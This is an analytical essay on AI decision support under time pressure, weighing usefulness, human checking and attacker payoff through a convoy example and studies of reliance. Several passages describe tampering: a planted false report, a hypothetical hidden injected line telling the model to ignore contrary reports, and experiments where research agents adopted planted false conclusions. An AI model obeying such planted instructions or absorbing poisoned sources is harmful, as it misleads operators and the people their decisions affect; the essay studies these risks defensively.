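# AI Usefulness, Operator Reliance and Attack Payoff Under Time Pressure

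## What is the claim, and how could it be true?

A decision support system is software that analyses information and recommends an answer or an action, leaving the decision to a person. Systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can take in dozens of documents and return one assessment in a couple of minutes, so they appeal to people who must decide quickly. Two standing worries are that people may stop checking the answers and that somebody may tamper with the documents. One claim about deployed AI is that the tasks where it helps most are also the tasks where people check it least and where an attacker gains most by corrupting its answer.

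Suppose an analyst at a relief agency has 30 minutes to decide, from 40 reports, which of several flooded towns gets the next convoy. The analyst cannot read all the reports in time, so a language model reads them and answers that the bridge to one town is out and the convoy should go to another. This is multi-source synthesis, which means combining many reports, records or sensor readings into one assessment. The analyst is the operator, the person who receives the answer and decides whether to act on it. The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to acting. It is moderate here because the machine reads and recommends, but a person sends the trucks.

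The flood is invented, but people do this kind of work. Relief organisations have to reconcile government bulletins, NGO publications, news and internal reports, often "under severe time constraints", as *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) puts it. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives a military illustration in which AI agents combine intercepted communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts from nearby civilians, and give a targeting analyst a ranked list. When new intelligence suggests the target is about to move, the analyst asks for new strike options that use only the forces already in position.

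Reliance is how far the operator's decision follows the AI's output, and overreliance is following it when it is wrong. A common explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself. Another explanation is that the verification cost, the time and effort needed to establish whether an AI's answer is right, is sometimes more than the operator has available.

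Suppose that somebody who wants the convoy elsewhere has planted one of the 40 reports, written in the style of the others, which falsely says that a bridge is down. The security specialist Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains why this is hard to rule out. A system that fetches outside material to answer a question adds that material to the model's input, and Rescorla advises treating a model's behaviour as untrustworthy once any of its input comes from a third party. Two kinds of tampering matter here. Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data, or the records it consults, so that its output is wrong. Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in material the AI reads, which it then follows. For example, the false report might contain a hidden line telling the model to disregard every message that describes the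 bridge as open. The US standards agency NIST (2025) instead reserves "data poisoning" for training data and classes poisoned document collections under indirect prompt injection. The difference hardly matters to the analyst, since a false report can get the convoy diverted even if it contains no instructions.

### Three links and a coupling

The claim has three links, and any of them could fail while the others held.

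1. Short deadlines and large numbers of sources make the AI's help more valuable.
2. Short deadlines and large numbers of sources lower the catch rate, which is the share of wrong or tampered outputs that somebody stops before anyone acts on them.
3. Short deadlines and large numbers of sources raise the attack payoff, which is what an attacker expects to gain from corrupting an AI's output, less the cost of trying.

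The coupling is the further claim that usefulness, weak checking and attack payoff rise together across tasks and peak in the same ones. It does not follow from the three links. Deadlines could raise all three on average even if an attacker's most valuable target were an unhurried procurement decision, or if AI helped most in programming, where automatic tests catch many mistakes. The difference matters to anyone writing deployment rules because, if the peaks coincide, keeping AI out of the dangerous tasks means giving up much of what it is good for.

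The payoff link also depends on the checking link. If hurried operators catch fewer bad answers, the attacker's payoff rises even if nothing else changes. To that extent, the two links are one finding counted twice. The payoff link also covers how much a wrong answer is worth to the attacker and how much effort it takes to cause one.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways come closest to stating the whole claim. They write that these systems speed up military decisions and produce recommendations "difficult to independently verify under time pressure", and that adversarial compromise can directly affect the use of force even where a human formally remains in control. They also expect automation bias to be worst where a system combines several analytical steps into one recommendation in a fast-moving setting, which fits the analyst's half hour. But their memo is an argument about risk, based on failures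 that researchers have seen in experiments with leading models. They do not measure whether usefulness, weak checking and attack payoff are correlated across tasks.

### Why one cause might produce all three

The AI is useful because the analyst doesn't have time to read all 40 reports before the deadline. An analyst with a free day could read them without it. If the only way to check the AI's answer is to read every report, the same deadline also makes checking impossible.

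Let T be the time before the decision, R the time the task takes by hand, A the time the AI takes and V the time a full check takes. The operator needs the AI to meet the deadline when R > T, and has time to check its work fully only when V ≤ T − A. No task satisfies both conditions if V is about as large as R, but many do if V is far smaller.

So everything depends on V, which varies enormously. The AI researcher Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a while to solve and almost no time to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. The analyst's summary seems closer to the essay than to the sudoku, although length alone is a poor guide.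 *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026), which discusses scientists who work with AI, points out that a brief answer may contain a hidden assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess. An analyst who has worked on the same river valley for ten years has a smaller V than a newcomer looking at the same 40 reports.

Celik and Al-Hashimi also note that a scientist can leave an AI's suggestion unchecked for weeks without harm, as long as no further claim or decision depends on it. They call the outstanding work "verification debt". The analyst can't postpone the check in this way, because the convoy leaves in half an hour.

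The best evidence on how much V governs what people do comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Across five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Earlier studies had repeatedly found that showing people the AI's explanation did not reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanation in those experiments had taken about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little to gain by checking. In easy mazes, explanations again did not reduce overreliance. They did reduce it in harder mazes, where following an explanation saved much more work than it did in easy ones, compared with solving the maze from scratch. The benefit shrank when the researchers made the explanations harder to follow. Overreliance also fell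 when they paid more for correct answers.

In these results, difficulty alone did not stop people from checking. Their choice depended on how much effort checking took compared with the alternatives. They had time to check, and those who didn't had decided, perhaps not consciously, that it wasn't worth the trouble. Under a hard deadline, even a diligent operator has no time for some checks. An analyst can't tell from a log of accepted answers whether operators chose not to check or were unable to, but more money or a stern warning can help only when they had a choice.

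The payment result also counts against the claim. People check more when they have more at stake, and the decisions that attackers most want to corrupt are often the ones operators most want to get right. The coupling holds only if the deadline reduces checking by more than the higher stakes increase it.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) builds a general theory around the effort of verifying an AI's answer. Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanation helps a decision only so far as it lets the person verify the answer. A highlighted path through a maze does this, because the person can trace it and see whether it reaches the exit. A list of the factors that weighed most in a prediction about reoffending does not, because knowing the factors does not settle whether the prediction is right. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged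 that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the others they did not, and in the remaining three the gain appeared without the explanation, so it is unclear whether the explanation had any effect. The split is striking, but the evidence is weakened because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the outcomes had been published.

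A simulation makes the same idea more explicit. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) gives each simulated person three options on every task: do it alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or verify the answer, which takes time, effort and mental friction. Each person picks the option that looks best given their current belief about the AI. When the AI is poor, overreliance rises from about 0.02 on the easiest tasks to 0.38 on the hardest. When it is good, overreliance reaches only 0.16 on the hardest. These results call for caution because some of the rise is built in. Biswas makes verification more burdensome on harder tasks, and the AI also errs more on them. The model also has no deadline. Its assumption about learning is more interesting. The simulated people find out whether an answer was right only if they verify it, and otherwise form a better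 impression of the AI than it deserves. Under this assumption, an operator who never has time to check would not learn from experience why checking was worthwhile.

### The forty reports in numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative. Each report takes 6 minutes to read, so reading all 40 would take 240 minutes. The AI takes 2 of the 30 minutes available, leaving 28, which is enough to read four reports. An attacker has planted one of the 40, and a reader who opens it recognises it as false 80% of the time.

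Six minutes per report is plausible. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an experiment in which people had 10 minutes to examine an AI answer with citations. Those using the comparison tool opened a median of two source papers, and one participant spent 6.5 minutes on the results section of a single paper. A field report is usually easier to read than a scientific paper, but the analyst is looking for a forgery, which may take more time.

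If the analyst opens four reports at random, there is a 10% chance that the planted one is among them, and 80% of 10% is a catch rate of 8%. Checking those four reports takes nearly all the available time.

People don't really check at random. Peer reviewers, like operators, have more to check than they have time for, and those who took part in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) gave priority to the claims that mattered most. That should work better than checking at random. But one reviewer also described leaving the related-work section of a technical paper unchecked if all of it looked reasonable, which gives an advantage to a forger, who tries to make fakes look reasonable.

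Suppose instead that the system marks which reports its decisive claim rests on. The claim that the bridge is out rests on four reports, including the planted one. The analyst reads those four in the same 24 minutes, and the catch rate is now 80%, ten times as high as before.

| What the analyst reads after the AI answers | Total minutes, including the AI's 2 | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0% |
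| 4 reports at random | 26 | 8% |
| 10 reports at random | 62 | 20% |
| 20 reports at random | 122 | 40% |
| All 40 reports | 242 | 80% |
| The 4 reports behind the decisive claim | 26 | 80% |

With random checking, every further 6 minutes raises the catch rate by two percentage points, so the catch rate rises almost linearly with the deadline. This is the simplest form of the checking link. Tracing breaks the link, because it gives the analyst in 26 minutes the protection that reading everything would give in four hours. Verification time therefore depends partly on the task and partly on how the system presents its answer.

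Some experimental evidence supports that last step. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, with about 30% of the answers deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant passages, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. People with the passages were faster than those with the full article and comparably accurate. People with the explanations were also faster, but they missed more of the errors. In a smaller comparison in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people saw evidence for a claim either ranked and revealed step by step or as a selected set. Ranking raised successful verification from 74% to 94% and cut the average number of sentences read from 3.85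 to 2.48. Most of the gain came from fewer people giving up undecided, a share that fell from 23% to 5%, while wrong decisions fell only from 3% to 1%.

Both experiments tested something a little easier than the analyst's problem. Their participants had to decide whether a claim matched its source or had support in the evidence. A planted report passes the matching test because the AI summarizes it faithfully and cites it correctly, even though the report is false and the bridge is still standing. Tracing brings the analyst to the right document, but the analyst then has to notice that it is false. The 80% stands for the chance of noticing, and it is purely an assumption that could easily be too high. NIST notes that attackers can hide injected instructions in parts of a document that are not visible, so the model processes text that the human reader doesn't see.

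Tracing also cannot reveal a report the AI left out, because it leads only to the reports behind the answer. Suppose an aid worker's message that trucks are crossing the bridge was among the 40, and the model discarded it as irrelevant. The analyst could open every cited report and find nothing wrong. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper by the developers of an AI research tool, describes this failure in their own software. The tool screens documents in batches before reading them, and when it wrongly discards one, the error is "silent and unrecoverable". Their partial remedy is to record how deeply the software read each source, because an answer "synthesised from 100 sources" may rest on the abstracts alone for 70 of them. Attackers can also cause omissions. NIST lists attacks that make a system suppress or hide particular sources, and an attacker who can do that doesn't need to write a convincing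 lie. Fok and Weld observe the same limit in checking mazes, where a valid path proves that there is a way out but an invalid one does not prove that there is none.

### When an attack pays

Whether anyone would bother to plant the report depends on four quantities. Let *s* be the chance that planted material changes the AI's answer, *d* the catch rate, *G* what the attacker gains if the operator acts on the wrong answer, and *K* the cost of the attempt. The attack pays when

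s × (1 − d) × G > K.

Similar conditions appear in the security literature. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack is worthwhile when its benefit times the chance of escaping detection exceeds its cost. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) calculates an attack's payoff as the chance of success times the value at stake, minus the cost, and lets the chance of success depend on what each side spends. A more careful forgery likewise costs more and presumably works better, so *s* and *K* tend to rise together.

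Suppose s = 0.3, G = 100 and K = 5, with G and K in the same units. With four reports checked at random, the expected gain is 0.3 × 0.92 × 100 = 27.6, and the net payoff is 22.6. With tracing, the expected gain falls to 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6, and the net payoff to 1. The net payoff reaches zero when the catch rate d is 1 − K/(s × G), or about 83%.

That threshold is just above the 80% that reading can achieve, so no amount of reading makes the attack unprofitable in this example. Even if an analyst spent four hours reading all 40 reports, the attacker would have a net payoff of 1. With tracing in place, raising *K* from 5 to 6 would make the attack unprofitable, but without tracing *K* would have to reach 27.6.

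Without the AI, the analyst could read five of the 40 reports in 30 minutes. The analyst would have a one in eight chance of reading the planted report, and a 2.5% chance of reading it and being fooled. Even if being fooled always settled the decision, the attacker would expect a return of 2.5 on an outlay of 5. On these numbers, the attack is worthwhile only when the analyst uses the AI. The AI is useful because it reads everything, but that also guarantees that it reads the planted report. The comparison somewhat favors the unaided analyst, since a clever attacker would make the planted report seem urgent enough to be opened early, and an analyst who reads only five of the 40 reports will make plenty of mistakes even without an attack.

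Experiments can inform only one figure here, the value of *s*. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI research agents 100 report-writing tasks and added documents supporting a specific false conclusion to the material the agents could retrieve. No report adopted the false conclusion without such a document, but an average of 54.7% did with one, across six combinations of open-source agent and model. Adding more documents made little difference in those systems, where the average peaked at 61% with three. In Google's Gemini Deep Research, 27% of reports adopted the false conclusion with one document and 54% with three.

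So 0.3 is close to the Gemini figure for one document and low for the open-source systems. If *s* were 0.547, the net payoff would be about 45 with random checking and about 6 with tracing, and the catch rate needed to bring the payoff to zero would be 91%. The agents in these tests could still be misled even though they had access to the open web, so 39 honest reports may not be enough to counteract a single false one. However, Zhu and colleagues varied the number of false documents but not the number of honest ones, and the result could differ if several reports flatly contradicted the planted one.

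Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five AI models, each able to search the web, had all judged misleading when asked about them one at a time. The falsehoods could therefore be detected, but agents assembling a long report still adopted them.

### What would count against the claim

The usefulness link would be in doubt if AI helped most where answers are easy to check, and there are plausible reasons to expect that. Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, because training works by scoring huge numbers of attempts. On that view, AI should be strongest at sudoku-like work, where the coupling is weakest. Early adoption fits this view. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) note in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the first widely used systems clustered around chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the output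 in seconds. But they expect a growing set of tasks to become cheap to automate and too expensive to verify, because the cost of automation keeps falling while human time limits how cheap verification can get. They call this set the "Runaway Risk Zone" and expect competition to push firms to deploy AI there anyway. Wei's argument is also about where AI performs best, which may not be where its help is worth most to someone short of time, as the claim requires. The analyst, for example, may get more value from a mediocre summary of 40 reports than from a flawless sudoku solver.

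The checking link would fail if hurried people caught as many errors as unhurried ones. Experiments that vary the deadline could test this. Hurried operators might compensate by going straight to the decisive claim, as the better peer reviewers seem to do. Or unhurried operators might not check either, in which case overreliance would be real but the deadline would have little to do with it. Most of the table above is based on the assumption that people spend the time they are given on checking.

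Easy verification would undermine the proposed cause without refuting the links. If tracing, ranked evidence and similar aids lowered V for most synthesis tasks, deadlines and weak checking would no longer go together, and the coupling would look specific to one generation of software. The omitted report is the main reason to doubt that these aids would be enough.

The payoff link would fail if attackers preferred slow tasks, and they might. The formula has no term for speed. A deadline helps the attacker by lowering *d*, and perhaps by ensuring that the truth comes out too late to matter, but it also leaves little time to get the planted material into the pile, which may raise *K*. A false entry in a reference database that people consult at leisure can stay there for months and affect many answers, so the attacker collects *G* many times for a single *K*. If attackers mostly target slow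 tasks like this, the most profitable targets are not the tasks with the most hurried operators, however badly those operators check.

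## Where does AI help most when time is short?

The first link is the claim that AI's help is worth more when the deadline is short and there are many sources. Plenty of evidence shows that AI is fast, but a two-minute summary of 40 reports can still give the relief analyst the wrong town for the convoy. An experiment may measure how quickly people finish, how much work they get through or how often they are right, and a gain on one of these measures can hide a loss on another.

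### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a decision support system that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed through a series of exercises. It puts satellite images, drone video and other data on one map, marks possible targets and helps staff match them with weapons. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

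Probasco compares the staffing of two cells, one that fought a war and one that took part in exercises. Probasco leaves out operational details because the system is in use, and gives no error rate for either cell. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the ratio in Probasco's passage is between numbers of people.

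CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in its explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. CSIS adds that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It bases this on people being able to validate the AI's labels, but the second link puts that checking in doubt. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early use of the technology in Somalia reduced harm.

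The case for usefulness doesn't depend on these ratios, though. Without software, nobody would look at most of the images one satellite company collects. CSIS also reports its technology chief's estimate that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of them.

### Speed, volume and accuracy

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of planning experiments called DASH, which compared human staff with AI tools. In the second experiment, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), people drew up three attack plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools drew up ten in roughly eight seconds, about 400 times faster per plan. But some of the AI's plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle, such as failing to pick the right kind of sensor for the weather. An officer needs to know a good deal about sensors to notice such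 an error, and has ten plans to check instead of three.

The third experiment also showed a gain in accuracy. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97% of the best AI tool's plans were viable, against 48% of the plans people made in about 19 minutes. Seven teams brought tools, so a commander can't infer from the best tool's result how a typical one would perform. The organisers could not fully simulate the weather, so people entered its effects, such as airfield closures, by hand. The third experiment may therefore have been a weak test of the mistake that caused trouble in the second.

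Emergency medicine has better measurements of quality. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) asked emergency physicians to compare one-sentence patient summaries without knowing whether an AI or a physician had written them. The AI worked from records averaging about 5,600 words. Across 99 cases, its summaries scored 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.40 for those by the treating physicians. This is the kind of multi-source synthesis the claim is about. However, the researchers did not measure time, and their reviewers checked the summaries only against the written records, which may have penalised physicians for including things they had learned from the patient.

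In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 cases without AI and later edited AI drafts for the same cases. The median time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds, and the quality of the notes improved. Some of the time saved may be due to familiarity, since the physicians had seen every case in the earlier session, with only an hour's break between the sessions.

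Another hospital result fits the claim less well. *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (2024) compared AI with physicians at three moments in real emergency cases, from triage to admission. Hoodline (2026), covering the research when it reached the journal *Science*, reported that the AI was right or very close in about 67% of 76 cases at triage, against 55% and 50% for two physicians. The gap shrank as more information came in, so the AI's lead was widest at the most urgent moment, when there was the least to read. In the first link, short deadlines and large numbers of sources affect AI's usefulness in the same way, but they didn't here.

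In security operations, where analysts watch a network for intruders, the attacker sets the deadline. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an AI agent that had entered an Argentine healthcare organisation's network and switched tactics 29 seconds after the defences blocked its first attempt. Evidence on how much AI helps defenders is thinner. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, lists a 2023 Microsoft trial in which 149 novices worked 25.9% faster and 7% more accurately with the company's assistant. The gain on summarising an incident was 46.2%. This partly supports the idea that AI helps most with synthesis, but Microsoft was testing its own product on beginners.

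The widest gap between speed and accuracy is in research work. Macnamara (2026) discusses an experiment by Jansen and colleagues in which eight language models extracted hundreds of thousands of data points from thousands of studies in under an hour. Jansen and colleagues estimated that the same job would take a person more than 6,500 hours. Accuracy varied from high to low depending on the variable, so anyone using the output has to check some variables by hand to find out which ones to trust.

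AI clearly helps with hurried synthesis and sometimes improves its quality. These experiments don't show whether time pressure makes AI more helpful, because none of them set the same task with a short and a long deadline and compared how much AI added.

### Does the person add anything?

Many of these comparisons set AI against people, but an operator works with the AI and makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g*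 = −0.23).

The average conceals a split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the pooled experiments shows both patterns with the same design and the same AI accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
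| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task better than the AI also know better when to overrule it.

This matters for hurried work because a deadline lowers a person's performance more than the AI's. The relief analyst might well beat the AI given a free day, but probably not with 30 minutes for 40 reports. Hurry therefore makes tasks less like the bird task and more like the hotel task, where people gain a lot from the AI but mostly by following it. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) uses the term "substitution" for people adopting answers the AI already had. To the extent that the gain is substitution, usefulness and reliance are the same thing, and people adopt a corrupted answer just as they would a correct one.

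There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. The pooled experiments measured ordinary errors, so a person who slightly lowers an AI's accuracy when its sources are sound could still be worth having when somebody has tampered with them. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, which arguably include reading 40 reports in half an hour.

Newer AI has not closed the gap. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). That loss is larger than in 2024, though the margins of error overlap. There had been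 some reason to hope for improvement, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its 2022–23 studies. The pooled figures mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, which Vaccaro and colleagues warn are not equivalent for practical decisions.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* also describes research in which the combined judgments of people and AI systems beat either alone, because the two make different errors. However, a person still has to form a separate diagnosis, which is a drawback when time is short.

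### Where the saved time goes

In the convoy example, the AI finishes in 2 minutes and leaves the analyst 28 minutes. AI weakens the coupling if the analyst uses that time to check its work, but strengthens it if a manager notices that the job now takes 2 minutes and assigns 15 convoys per half hour.

CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, as saying that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If those figures are taken literally and AI cuts the gathering time to zero, which is a generous assumption, the same staff could handle ten times as many targets and still spend about three times as long analysing each one. Each target would get 10% of the old working time, all of it for analysis, compared with 3% before.

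Now suppose the number of targets stays the same and the staff shrinks to a hundredth of its size, as in the 18th Airborne comparison. Each target then gets 1% of the old working time, which is a third of the time that analysis alone used to take. On Cukor's figures, the break-even point is about 33 times as many targets per person. People who argue that AI leaves more time for judgment can be right only up to that point.

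Probasco reports that Army leaders hope firing units will make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" about targets in an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Actual use is harder to judge. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate that US strikes on Iran settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, and reports that the Pentagon and Palantir, the company that supplies Maven, declined to comment on its performance. The estimate doesn't show how many people reviewed each target or for how long.

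The three physicians in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) made the opposite choice. They reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases and rated them about as good as their own, but reported no significant time savings because they remained responsible for the patients and checked everything. Although the pilot was small, it shows that thorough checking can take up the time AI drafting saves. An organisation that has already counted that time as savings cannot also rely on it for checking.

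### Inherent and self-imposed deadlines

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish time scarcity that is inherent in a situation from scarcity that people have "induced". Their example of an inherent deadline is nuclear early warning, since a missile typically hits less than 30 minutes after launch.

The argument that AI gives people more time is also strongest here. Leaders facing a possible attack have only one decision to make, so they can use the minutes AI saves to check the warning or think about the response, rather than to make more decisions. There is some reason to think this would help, because *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people followed AI less blindly when they had enough time after receiving its advice.

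Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI would free up any time. A high accuracy rate does not show whether a given alarm is one of the rare false ones, AI can make mistakes that no person would make, and its reasoning is hard to inspect. Somebody has to check the alarm because of what a false one could lead to, and the check may take as much time as the AI saved.

The disagreement depends on how long it takes to check the AI's output. If people take R minutes to assess a warning, and the AI takes A minutes plus V minutes of checking, the AI saves time only when V < R − A. Suppose that impact is 25 minutes away, that people need 10 minutes and that the AI needs 1. Leaders would have 15 minutes to decide without AI, 20 with AI and a 4-minute check, and 12 with AI and a 12-minute check. Amoroso and colleagues give no estimate of V, so their argument shows only that the gain could vanish. Staff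 would also have to verify a warning from people, so only the extra checking that AI requires should count against it.

Their example of induced scarcity is Israel's use of AI to generate targets in Gaza. They cite investigative reports in which anonymous sources said that output rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, that superiors judged staff by the number of targets, and that each review took about 20 seconds. No incoming missile forced that pace. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and attribute the outcome to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. In both accounts, the people in charge chose how much uncertainty to accept.

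Deadlines that a commander can withdraw, such as quotas, call for different rules from those a commander can't delay, such as an incoming missile. Many deadlines are a mixture of the two. A targeting cell may hurry because the target is about to move, because headquarters wants a higher count, or because it expects the enemy's staff to be using AI as well, and the analyst with 72 seconds may not know which reason applies.

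## Do people check AI less when they are hurried?

An analyst with 72 seconds per target cannot check much, but the time limit alone doesn't tell us how many of the AI's mistakes get through. To test the effect of hurry, researchers give people an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong and vary how long they have to decide.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with a real AI model's prediction on the screen. About half of the predictions were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. In both rounds, a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images.

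To measure reliance, Rosbach and colleagues compared the expert's first estimate I, the AI's prediction A and the expert's final estimate F:

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|).

Reliance is 0 if the expert keeps the first estimate and 1 if the expert adopts the AI's. For example, if a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI predicts 40%, and the pathologist's final answer is 35%, reliance is 15 / (5 + 15) = 0.75. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, and chance alone would seldom produce a difference this large (p = 0.017). The effect is still small, since it would move the pathologist's final answer in this example from 29.6% to 30.8%.

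Some of the increase in measured reliance may also be noise, because the formula ignores the direction of a change. If the pathologist's final answer were 10%, further from the AI than before, reliance would still be 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25. Two estimates made a fortnight apart will differ for many reasons besides the AI, and hurried estimates probably differ more. A second analysis, which takes direction into account, gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Noise could still explain part of that difference, because a noisier first estimate would also get less weight in this analysis.

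The experts did not accept more wrong advice when hurried. Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing, and the expert then followed a wrong prediction to the other side. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) both with and without the countdown. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. But there were only 19 cases in each condition, and the individual errors varied so widely that the difference could easily be chance.

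The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the experts must have missed more than 7% of the AI's errors. They changed their assessments to agree with the AI 67 times, and in 38 of those cases their first assessment had been right.

Even so, the AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 points to 11.7 when they were unhurried, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they were hurried. Hurried experts with the AI were therefore closer to the truth, on average, than unhurried experts without it. Experience mattered about as much as the countdown, with reliance 0.06 lower for each step up a four-step scale of years in practice.

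### Searching luggage and matching faces

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray of a bag in an airport screening task. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had an unreliable one. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the bag, and the shorter limit reduced performance with or without an aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter limit reduced performance only for people working alone.

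Later papers have cited this result loosely. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as a case of people relying less on automation when time is short, but Rieger and Manzey's own summary covers how well people performed and includes no fall in reliance. The result does count against the idea that hurried people might do better overall because they defer to a good aid. Neither experiment found any benefit from time pressure, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

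People can search carefully and still miss a knife, so performance measures checking only indirectly. Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* measured checking more directly, using mouse movements to track how much of a simulated medical image people searched for target letters. People searched less when they were hurried, and also when they had an automated aid. With a highly reliable aid, time pressure no longer hurt their performance, but the person and the aid together did worse than the aid alone, however much time people had.

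In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices 5 or 10 seconds per bag and an aid that was right 85% of the time. People with less time detected weapons less well, and when a bag held no weapon they uncovered less of the image before deciding, which is direct evidence that hurried people look at less. Whether they were wrong to do so depends on how good the aid is. In each block of 60 bags, half held a weapon, and the aid raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon, so its all-clears were right 22 times out of 23. Someone with five seconds has good reason to search less after an all-clear with that record, although a smuggler would try to exploit the aid's misses.

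*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) found a similar result with a larger sample. In the study, 129 members of the public saw two photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether they showed the same person. They gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their answer on 17.7% of trials when they had 2 seconds and on 14.8% when they had 10 seconds.

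Hua and colleagues describe this as greater reliance, but they also point out that hurried people make more mistakes and so disagree more often with an accurate system. The reported averages imply that people's first answers were right about 63% of the time after 2 seconds and 68% after 10. If the system's errors were unrelated to theirs, people disagreed with it on roughly 39% of trials after 2 seconds and 35% after 10, and switched to its answer in about 45% and 42% of those disagreements. On this rough calculation, more than half of the extra switching came from more frequent disagreement, and people were only slightly more likely to switch when they disagreed.

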